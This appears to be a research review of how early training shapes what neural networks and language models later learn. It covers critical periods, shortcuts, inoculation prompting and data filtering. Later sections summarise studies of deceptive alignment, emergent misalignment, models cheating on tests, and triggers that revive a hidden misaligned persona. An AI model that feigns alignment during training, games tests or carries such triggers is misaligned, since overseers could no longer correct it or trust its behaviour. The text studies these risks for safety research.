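Most of the networks described so far had learned the core feature alongside the shortcut, so a new last layer could repair them. The repair failed when a network had not learned the core feature, as with the pictures of cars and trucks at ρ = 1, where the training data never required it. More seriously, early training might leave a network unable to learn a feature even after the data begin to require it.

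### How a network can lose the ability to learn

When a hidden unit's weighted inputs sum to a negative number, its output is zero, and so is the gradient on its incoming weights. If early training makes the sum negative for every training example, the unit is dead. It contributes nothing, and training cannot correct its weights unless its inputs change. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) summarises earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Sokar and colleagues found that nearly inactive units accumulated during training and that resetting them helped the systems keep learning. But Lyle and colleagues found that the number of dead units is a poor measure of lost plasticity.

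Active units can also be redundant. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so without noise they stay identical and compute nothing that a single unit couldn't. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) argues that frozen and duplicate units are a by-product of feature learning, because training compresses the network's representations into a few directions. This compression is efficient for the current task but leaves fewer directions for learning the next one.

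Small weights also slow learning, as Rubruck and colleagues proposed for their bug networks, and the effect grows with depth. If a feature reaches the output through one weight in each layer, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the others. With weights of 0.01, that product is 0.01 in a two-layer network and 0.0001 in a three-layer one. The feature can still grow, but training may end before it does. Learning may also stall because a neuron is already committed to another feature. In the Boolean networks of Qiu and colleagues, neurons dominated by the shortcut were fully active, but the gradient on their core weights averaged to zero.

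Several of these causes probably operate together. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that combinations of remedies tend to work best. Most experiments on plasticity switch abruptly from one task to another, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less loss of plasticity when the data changed gradually. This favours curricula that shift the data mixture in small steps.

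### Critical periods

Covering one of a kitten's eyes during an early stage of life, called a critical period, can permanently impair its sight in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar period in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They blurred the images by shrinking each one from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They varied how many epochs each network trained on blurred images, then trained each one on sharp images for 160 more. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images.

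They then applied the blur for 40 epochs at different points in training. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and little or none when it began late. A similar pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so shrinking step sizes can't be the whole explanation.

Other early disturbances did much less harm than blur. Networks that started with upside-down images or permuted class labels soon recovered their normal accuracy, and even pure noise was less harmful. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about images from noise, whereas it learns from blur that they have no fine detail. Permuted labels change only the link between features and answers, which the network could relearn. By analogy, a shortcut should do more lasting harm when it changes which features form than when it changes only how the last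 layers weigh them. The analogy is loose because blur hides part of the image, while a shortcut usually leaves the core feature visible.

To explain the timing, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which is high when small changes to the weights greatly alter the network's output probabilities. Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving, and the network was most sensitive to blur when Fisher information was high. They interpret the fall as a loss of plasticity, but part of it may reflect the network's growing confidence. For a two-class network that assigns probability p to one class, the Fisher information about the output score is p(1−p), which drops from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

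Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that dead units are not necessary for a critical period. Their networks stack several layers of weights with no on-off units between them. In one experiment, two separate pathways, like two eyes, add their outputs together. Let k_a and k_b be how strongly each pathway has learned a feature, S the total strength needed and D the number of layers. If all the layers of a pathway start with equal weights, the equations reduce to

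dk_a/dt ∝ k_a^(2−2/D) · (S − k_a − k_b)

and the same for k_b with the letters swapped. With one layer, both pathways grow at the same rate. With more layers, the stronger one pulls ahead, and both stop once their sum reaches S. Suppose S = 1 and an early deficit in pathway B leaves A at 0.04 and B at 0.01. The equations then give these final shares:

| Layers | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
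| 1 | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% |

The same head start therefore matters much more in a deep network. In the researchers' simulations, early deficits determined which pathway learned each feature, while late deficits had almost no effect. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a similar result for image networks with two inputs. When one input was blurred early in training, the networks still made little use of it throughout 180 epochs of normal training.

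The deprived pathway, B, could still learn. When Kleinman and colleagues permanently blocked pathway A from learning one feature, B learned that feature and no others. B had failed to learn the rest because A left no error for it to correct. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) likewise distinguishes this competition from a general loss of the ability to train. A shortcut holds back learning of the core feature in much the same way, but examples that contradict the shortcut produce errors that it cannot remove.

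The two-pathway network always ended up computing the same overall function, so this experiment does not show a loss of accuracy. Kleinman and colleagues did find a loss when they trained networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 known ones. The final table had rank 5, meaning that five underlying patterns generate all its entries. Three-layer networks that first trained for a long time on a rank-10 table kept some of the extra patterns and filled in the final table less accurately. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the earlier training did not reduce accuracy.

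Lasting harm thus required scarce data. When few entries are known, many tables fit them, and the network's starting point influences which one it finds. A network with only 56 images of waterbirds on land is in a similar position. However, the harm came from learning a complex table before a simpler one, whereas a shortcut is usually the simpler pattern. Starting with a table of rank 2 did no harm.

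### Warm-starting

Early training can reduce accuracy even when the kind of data never changes. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split image datasets at random into two halves. They trained networks to convergence on one half and then continued on the full set, a practice known as warm-starting. Other networks trained on the full set from random weights. The table gives their accuracy on held-out images:

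| Dataset and model | Optimiser | From random weights | Warm-started |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | Gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The ResNets on CIFAR-10 fitted the training images equally well whether or not they had first been trained on only half of them. But even a few epochs on that half were enough to lower test accuracy. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, was barely affected.

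During the second phase, new images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already fitted. Ash and Adams reduced this imbalance by shrinking every weight and adding a little noise before continuing:

θ ← λθ + noise

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor λ below 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing its answers. With two layers and λ = 0.6, a margin of 5 falls to 1.8. The probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.0067 to 0.14, so an example the network has already fitted produces an error signal about 21 times as large at the output. Shrinking the weights closed the accuracy gap, and the networks still trained faster than those started from random weights.

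The damage was reversible, since some combinations of learning rate and batch size also closed the gap, but training then took as long as starting from scratch. The networks that did well ended with weights very different from their warm start, so they had apparently recovered by forgetting most of the first phase.

### Capacity and Exposure Therapy

Larger networks may avoid the problem because they have spare units. Harwani and Zheng tested this in the image networks that first learned random labels. They listed the most active hidden units at the end of each phase and measured the overlap between the lists. As the networks got wider, both the overlap and the harm generally declined. This suggests that wide networks learned the real task with other units, while narrow ones had to reuse units committed to the random labels. But the evidence is a correlation, and at the strictest threshold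 for "most active" the overlap rose again in larger networks.

They then trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, the models trained on either English or one of four other kinds of text: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, both groups trained on three batches of English for every batch of the other kind. At all three sizes, models that started with the other text ended with a higher loss on English.

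The proposed remedy, Exposure Therapy, gives the network a sparse early sample of the later data. A tenth of the English text served as an exposure set and also stayed in the normal training data. At each step throughout training, a batch from this set replaced the scheduled batch with probability 0.3. This lowered the English loss for every kind of starting text, as well as the overall loss on English and the other text combined. In smaller text-classification experiments, models with less spare capacity needed more exposure, up to 20–30% of updates, to recover 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the target task from the start.

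The amount of English also differed between the groups, as these shares, calculated from the training schedules, show:

| Training | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other text first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other text first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

Exposure Therapy therefore increased the amount of English training by half, and some of the gain may come from the extra English rather than from its timing. The better overall loss may also come from the change in mixture, because the test text was half English and Exposure Therapy brought the training text closer to that proportion. Harwani and Zheng judged the runs long enough for convergence, which would make the total amount of English less important. But the largest model saw only about 1.4 bytes of text per weight, so its loss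 was probably still falling.

When the researchers reversed the order and put English first, Exposure Therapy generally still helped with the later text. When the second half contained no English, Exposure Therapy did little for code and mathematics but still helped with German and Finnish. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that mixing a small share of later training data into pretraining helped models retain what they learned from that data when they were fine-tuned further.

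Neither study involved a shortcut. For shortcuts, the equivalent would be to mix a small, steady supply of counterexamples into a shortcut-heavy first phase. Adding capacity doesn't always help either. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large dense networks lost more plasticity than small ones, while large networks with most connections removed kept it.

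### Suppressing an early strategy

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) suppressed a single strategy in BERT for part of its training, whereas changing the data alters many features at once. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and its attention heads determine how much each word draws on every other word. At around 20,000 training steps, some heads abruptly specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model starts to handle difficult grammar correctly.

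To control this pattern, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ · Σγ

Here γ is the attention between two grammatically linked words, and the sum covers all such pairs in the text. A positive λ discourages the pattern and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language tasks, and BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one.

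| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Fully suppressing grammatical attention harmed grammar, so the pattern is useful. But it also competes with another strategy, which appeared at around 6,000 steps under suppression and probably treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. Brief suppression let this strategy develop somewhat, and grammatical attention then formed sooner and more strongly. If suppression continued after the alternative was established, the usual sharp rise in grammatical attention never occurred. Ending suppression while the alternative was still emerging produced the worst models.

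The small benefit of brief suppression was no longer significant in longer runs, so brief suppression seems to speed up learning rather than permanently improve the network. The loss of the transition after long suppression is stronger evidence that one early strategy can shut out another, although the analysis stopped at 300,000 steps. Grammatical attention is not a shortcut in this report's sense, because the model needs it. The experiment is still relevant to delaying shortcuts, because whatever the network learns instead may also be hard to displace, and when the delay ends can matter as much as how long it lasts.

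### Two views of path dependence

Critical periods and competing strategies are both cases of path dependence in the broad sense that the outcome of training can depend on any detail of the process, not only the order of the data. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022) contrasts two extremes. When path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, and predicting the result requires knowing which features form first. When it is low, the runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

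As evidence of high path dependence, Hubinger cites 100 BERT models fine-tuned by McCoy and colleagues, which had nearly identical test scores but behaved differently on sentences with the subject and object swapped. In reinforcement learning, too, some runs of the same setup may succeed while others fail. Such differences can arise when an early feature removes the error that would have led the model to learn another, or when a feature depends on several parts that are useless on their own.

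Hubinger's main example of low path dependence is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples for a long time and then suddenly learns the exact rule. It ends with the same algorithm whatever it did before. Mingard and colleagues compared the chance of reaching a particular solution by gradient descent with the chance of drawing it at random from the starting weights that fit the data. The two probabilities were similar, which suggests that the path taken in training has little effect on the solution. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both views plausible.

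Some properties of a network can depend on the training path while others do not. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton trained networks on three simple tasks, both by grokking and by steady learning. The networks learned the same features but differed by up to a factor of ten in how efficiently they encoded them.

Agreement between random seeds also does not show that early interventions will fail. A deliberate change in the first few hundred steps might always produce an outcome that only one random start in a trillion would reach. Chen and colleagues found that grammatical attention emerged in the same brief window for every random seed, but that suppressing it for long enough prevented it. Some people would not call this path dependence, since normal runs all end in the same place. For curricula, this disagreement is mostly about words, because a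 curriculum is a deliberate intervention.

Random shuffling is also a weak test of whether order matters. At ρ = 0.95, the first 1,000 batches of 100 examples contain about 5% counterexamples in any shuffle, with a typical deviation of 0.07 percentage points. A curriculum might change that share to 1% or 50%. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract data before natural language produced lasting gains in question answering, while the same training afterwards produced none on average.

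### Same scores, different rules

Even the order of the training data can have large effects on a model's behaviour outside the training distribution. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the word error rates of six training runs of a speech model differed by at most 0.04 points on familiar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The runs started from the same weights, and the differences persisted without dropout, another source of randomness, so data order was the most likely cause. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that data order and starting weights had similar effects on behaviour outside the training distribution and no effect on accuracy within it.

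In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) investigated whether such differences reflect distinct solutions. They took BERT models fine-tuned on the same data, including those of McCoy and colleagues, and applied the same straight-line test as Lubana and colleagues. The models fell into clusters, with linear connections within each cluster but not between clusters. On MNLI, one cluster behaved as if sentences were unordered collections of words, while the other used rules that depend on sentence structure.

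With longer training on a paraphrase recognition task, models near the boundary drifted towards the cluster that generalised better, while those near the centre of the worse cluster became more firmly part of it. Only the random seed differed between these runs, so chance events early in fine-tuning apparently determined which rule a model would use.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found much more uniformity. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different starting weights and batches, and after each epoch recorded the share of networks that classified each image correctly. The shares clustered near 0 and 1, whereas independent errors at 70% accuracy would have put most of them within about 0.09 of 0.7. The networks got the same images right and learned them in much the same order. Different architectures also shared this order, with stronger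 ones first learning the images that weaker ones learned and then learning more.

The two findings are compatible because networks can get the same examples right using different rules. When the shortcut and the core feature both predict the correct label, a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. Hacohen and colleagues found that their networks agreed less on images less similar to the training data. The networks also didn't learn examples in a common order on some artificial datasets or with random labels, so that order depends on the structure of natural data as well as on the networks.

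Scale may reduce some of the variation. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds diverged sharply early in training, then slowly converged again, but only in larger models. Models that perform similarly on average text can still differ in ability. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across seeds, but *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data was fixed.

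These results suggest that path dependence is low for average loss and the order of learning, but higher for the rule a network applies when a shortcut and the core feature predict different labels. A study that measures only ordinary test accuracy would miss this second kind of dependence, which matters most here.

### Early proxies and later goals

Hubinger uses path dependence to reason about what goals an advanced AI system might acquire. His starting point is a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The trained agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. "Go right" is a proxy, a stand-in for the intended goal that works as long as the two agree. If path dependence is high, the argument runs as follows:

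1. Early training gives the system useful but imperfect proxies.
2. Further training improves its understanding of the world faster than its proxies, because the proxies already work most of the time.
3. Eventually, the system understands what its training rewards better than its proxies reflect it.
4. Training can close this gap by perfecting the proxies, by replacing them with a pointer to the system's own understanding of the intended goal, or by turning them into long-term goals. A system with long-term goals would behave well during training so that it could pursue those goals later.
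5. In the long-term case, good behaviour no longer depends on the proxies being right, so training stops correcting them.

Hubinger calls this outcome deceptive alignment. He considers it the most likely of the three because lengthening a goal's time horizon seems a smaller change than perfecting the goal or specifying exactly what to point to. He reaches the same conclusion for low path dependence, but for a different reason: almost any long-term goal would produce this outcome, and a simple one is easy to encode. His worry therefore doesn't depend on early training having lasting effects, but the hope of preventing the problem by intervening early does.

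In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk objects that making a goal long-term may not be simple, since the system must first be able to represent and plan for the distant future. He adds that a system that understands the training objective well enough to fake pursuing it already has a representation of that objective, so adopting it directly might be as easy as making another goal long-term.

Shortcut experiments can test the beginning of the argument. They show that networks often learn an easy proxy first, and they can measure whether the networks keep using it once the data contradict it. Some of Juneja and colleagues' models became more entrenched in their rule, while Han and colleagues' coloured-digit networks had a strongly biased start but still learned the core feature well. The experiments can also show whether a given early intervention changes the final rule.

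They cannot test the later steps, because an image classifier has no knowledge of its training and no plans for the future. The closest parallel is the network that Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned on images without boxes. It kept its response to boxes because that response caused no errors during fine-tuning. But when a box pointed to the wrong class, the network made a visible error that training could have corrected. A deceptively aligned system would, by assumption, answer correctly on every counterexample in training, so there would be no error to correct.

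## Deliberate exposure to unwanted patterns in language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice with toxic or deceptive text. They can remove it from the training data, or leave it in and correct the model afterwards. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour with much smaller sets of examples or feedback. Pretraining on toxic text and then correcting the model in post-training roughly resembles a shortcut-first curriculum.

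### Adding toxic text to pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic pretraining text makes toxicity easier to remove later. They pretrained models with about a billion weights on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, mixed with text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% while keeping the amount of C4 text the same.

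Their reasoning starts from how networks store features. A network with more features than dimensions has to let the features' directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

Here v_i is the unit vector in the feature's direction. A feature with an entanglement of 0 can change without affecting the others. In a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature was more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, its entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

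In the larger models, the researchers used classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of single attention heads. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate when 4chan text made up 25% of the training data than when there was none. More heads also yielded highly accurate classifiers, which matters because steering, the main correction method, uses only the 30 best heads. Steering shifts the activity of those heads away from toxicity while the model generates text.

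The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts, and the scores measure how toxic the models' continuations are, from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the prediction loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a correction damages the model's general ability.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
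|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic with any of the corrections. However, steering also damaged it more, so a fair comparison should match the two models' losses. Medium steering of this model and strong steering of the clean one led to similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the model trained on toxic text was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

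Further training to correct the models gave mixed results. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another, brought Toxigen toxicity to 27.5 in the model trained with 10% toxic data and 38.9 in the model trained without it, at almost the same loss. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the difference was less than two points. Toxicity after steering was lowest with about 10% toxic data and rose with more.

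High decodability could also make it easier for a corrected model to relapse, but Li and colleagues found no sign of this in one test, where they attacked the models with prompts optimised to elicit harmful answers. After strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model exposed to unwanted patterns.

The models trained on 4chan text also had more training text in total, and the researchers ran each mixture only twice. Adding the same amount of harmless forum text to another model's training data would show whether the toxicity itself was useful. The experiment also varied the amount of toxic text but not when it appeared in training, so it is evidence about exposure rather than order.

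### Filtering the text out

Several studies find that removing toxic text from training data reduces unwanted output, as Li and colleagues' uncorrected models would suggest. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39% of the sentences in a small pretraining set were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the smaller dataset does not fully explain the reduction in bias. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrote toxic passages instead of removing them, which cut GPT2-XL's probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18.

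*IF-GUIDE* (2025) challenges Li and colleagues more directly because it compares prevention with later correction. Its method suppresses the influence of toxic words during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in uncensored models, and up to three times less than with correction methods such as DPO.

Post-training can also remove most of the benefit of filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave. When the training data included extra text about well-behaved AI, filtering out other discussion of AI brought only marginal gains before post-training, and these largely disappeared afterwards.

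The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to withhold knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed biology text that could help someone build a weapon from the training data. The resulting models kept their general abilities and resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also considers filtering the safer option for dangerous capabilities while post-training safeguards remain weak. A model needs many specific facts to give dangerous technical help, but it doesn't need them to be rude, so success at withholding biology knowledge doesn't show that filtering is the best way to prevent toxicity.

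The timing of safety measures has received less attention. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that these measures worked best when they began at the start of pretraining or 20% of the way through, depending on how the model generated its answers. Starting earlier probably also gives the model more training with the measures, so timing alone may not explain the result.

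### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the unwanted pattern in the fine-tuning examples but changes the prompt to request that behaviour. Because the prompt asks for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a default. Developers leave the request out at test time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, all reviews that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2, so ambiance perfectly separated high scores from low ones (ρ = 1). Tags listing each review's topics made the shortcut easy to find. The test data reversed the correlation.

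The inoculation prompts described the shortcut, with wording such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The researchers tried six such prompts and averaged results over at least ten runs. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost by training with the shortcut. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse, so the change in prompt between training and testing does not by itself explain the benefit. Adding a warning only at test time made little difference. Inoculation also worked when food was the shortcut and there were no topic tags.

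Before any fine-tuning, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt made the model use the shortcut by subtracting the model's accuracy on the reversed data from its accuracy on data like the training set. This difference correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after inoculated training. For three other unwanted behaviours, the corresponding correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

They explain the pattern with a simple model. Let T₀ be how strongly the original model shows a trait without the prompt, T_p how strongly it does so with the prompt, and T* the level in the training data. Suppose training brings the prompted model to T*, and a fraction k of the change carries over to unprompted use. The unprompted level after training is then

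T₀ + k(T* − T_p)

If T₀ = 10, T* = 90 and k = 1, ordinary training raises the trait to 90, because without a special prompt T_p equals T₀. A prompt that already brings the trait to 70 limits the final level to 30, and one that brings it to 90 prevents any increase. In 32 measurements on GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1. The formula also predicts that, as a side effect, a prompt that elicits a desired trait will hinder the learning of that trait. In one test, asking for playful answers prevented the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy.

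Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, separated two traits that always occurred together. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained it with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but often in capitals. When they used a prompt requesting capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly used capitals.

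They also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced this effect on three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so inoculation reduced the wider change in behaviour without preventing the narrow one.

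The method can be sensitive to wording. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Their preliminary results also suggest that longer training can weaken the protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to elicit harmful behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused. Such prompts should give little protection, according to the formula above.

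### Behaviour that returns under other prompts

A model can behave well without the inoculation prompt and still misbehave when given a similar one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler would have. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of responses to questions with this instruction.

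The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It failed in one of ten training runs, and the researchers excluded that run from the later comparisons. In seven runs, the model claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of responses without a system prompt. But restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, compared with 31% without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of responses.

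The inoculated models still showed some unwanted behaviour without a system prompt. On general questions with the unusual formatting, they gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation.

Related prompts seem to bring the behaviour back by putting the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were better at bringing the behaviour back when they produced activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparing the text of the prompts alone. Using an invented word as the label does not necessarily prevent this. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), English synonyms for the invented word often still triggered misaligned behaviour, as did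 prompts that negated the instruction.

The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt requesting them. Given the same prompt, the trained model later gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on answers from the same reasoning process, but without the reasoning, reduced it to 6.3%, so the written reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

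These differences may help explain a more favourable result from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where the model trained on its own answers and reasoning. Their tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they did not measure how much misbehaviour the prompt could still trigger.

### Labelling a pattern and contradicting it later

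Inoculation labels the unwanted pattern while the model trains on it, whereas a shortcut-first curriculum lets the network learn the shortcut and contradicts it afterwards. Inoculation reduces the error signal that strengthens the shortcut. In the earlier two-class calculation, a confirming example strengthens the shortcut by 0.5 units in an untrained network, but by only 0.05 if a prompt already makes the model give the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.95. A shortcut-first curriculum leaves the initial error signal at full strength and relies on the large errors that counterexamples produce later.

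The label also weakens the signal for the core feature, just as a learned shortcut does. In this calculation, inoculation can protect a core feature that the model already uses, but does little to teach a new one. Llama could already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones before Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning with the inoculation prompt still improved on the original model, probably because the shortcut only narrows the score to a range, and the model had to read the review to choose a score within that range. The signal is weakened less in the example of Spanish and capitals, because most of the error on capitals remains when the prompt asks for Spanish.

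Labelling works even without counterexamples, as the restaurant reviews show. ETF-Debias, the image method that supplies the shortcut during training and replaces it with zeros at test time, follows the same principle. But developers must know the pattern well enough to describe it, whereas they can use a biased network to find counterexamples to a shortcut that nobody has named, if the data contain any.

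Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether later training could correct the misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. When a prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate on the standard test. In another experiment, they mixed the two kinds of data in a single dataset. When 20% of the data was insecure code, the standard test again showed little or no misalignment, but the coding prompt produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

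Training on the harmless data last therefore left much less misbehaviour than mixing it in, which fits the importance of the final phase in Curriculum Debiasing's Llama experiments. This comparison is not a controlled test of order, because the amounts of data and the training settings also differed. The harmless data was general conversation, so it may have offered few direct counterexamples in coding contexts, much as Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning images contained no boxes. Later correction may not be permanent either, since shortcut-rich training quickly overwrote early protection in Park and colleagues' networks.

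Labelling and contradiction can also work together. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used training sets in which 5% of the examples showed a desired trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these clean examples to make up 25% of training and paired them with varied prompts that did not request the unwanted trait. The remaining examples showed both traits and kept the inoculation prompt.

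Across six combinations of models and traits, this method reduced unwanted behaviour under prompts that did not request it. It also preserved more of the desired trait, on average, than ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so repetition alone does not explain the improvement. Mistakenly including unwanted behaviour among the clean examples substantially increased leakage, while mistakenly giving clean examples the inoculation prompt had little effect on it. The models could still produce the unwanted behaviour when asked.

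*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tried to block that access with a learned label that ordinary typed text could not reproduce. On programming tasks, the label removed the trigger for cheating on tests in two of three models. The third model already cheated almost every time when asked, and every method failed on it. The label did worse than Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method on agreement with wrong answers and on harassment.

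Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, applied a similar combination to hazardous biology. They placed a special token before hazardous sentences during further pretraining. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. The table shows accuracy without the token for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training | Hazardous biology | General knowledge and ordinary biology |
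|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Refusals and marked answers | 17.9% | 74.2% |

A model trained only on refusals gave fewer hazardous answers, but it also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 for the model trained on marked answers. The researchers then varied how many of the marked answers were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were more selective in their refusals, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This supports the idea that exposure can make correction more precise. But the method depends on the provider keeping control of both the token and the weights. *Deep Ignorance* studied models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. For such models, missing knowledge is a better safeguard than a hidden label.

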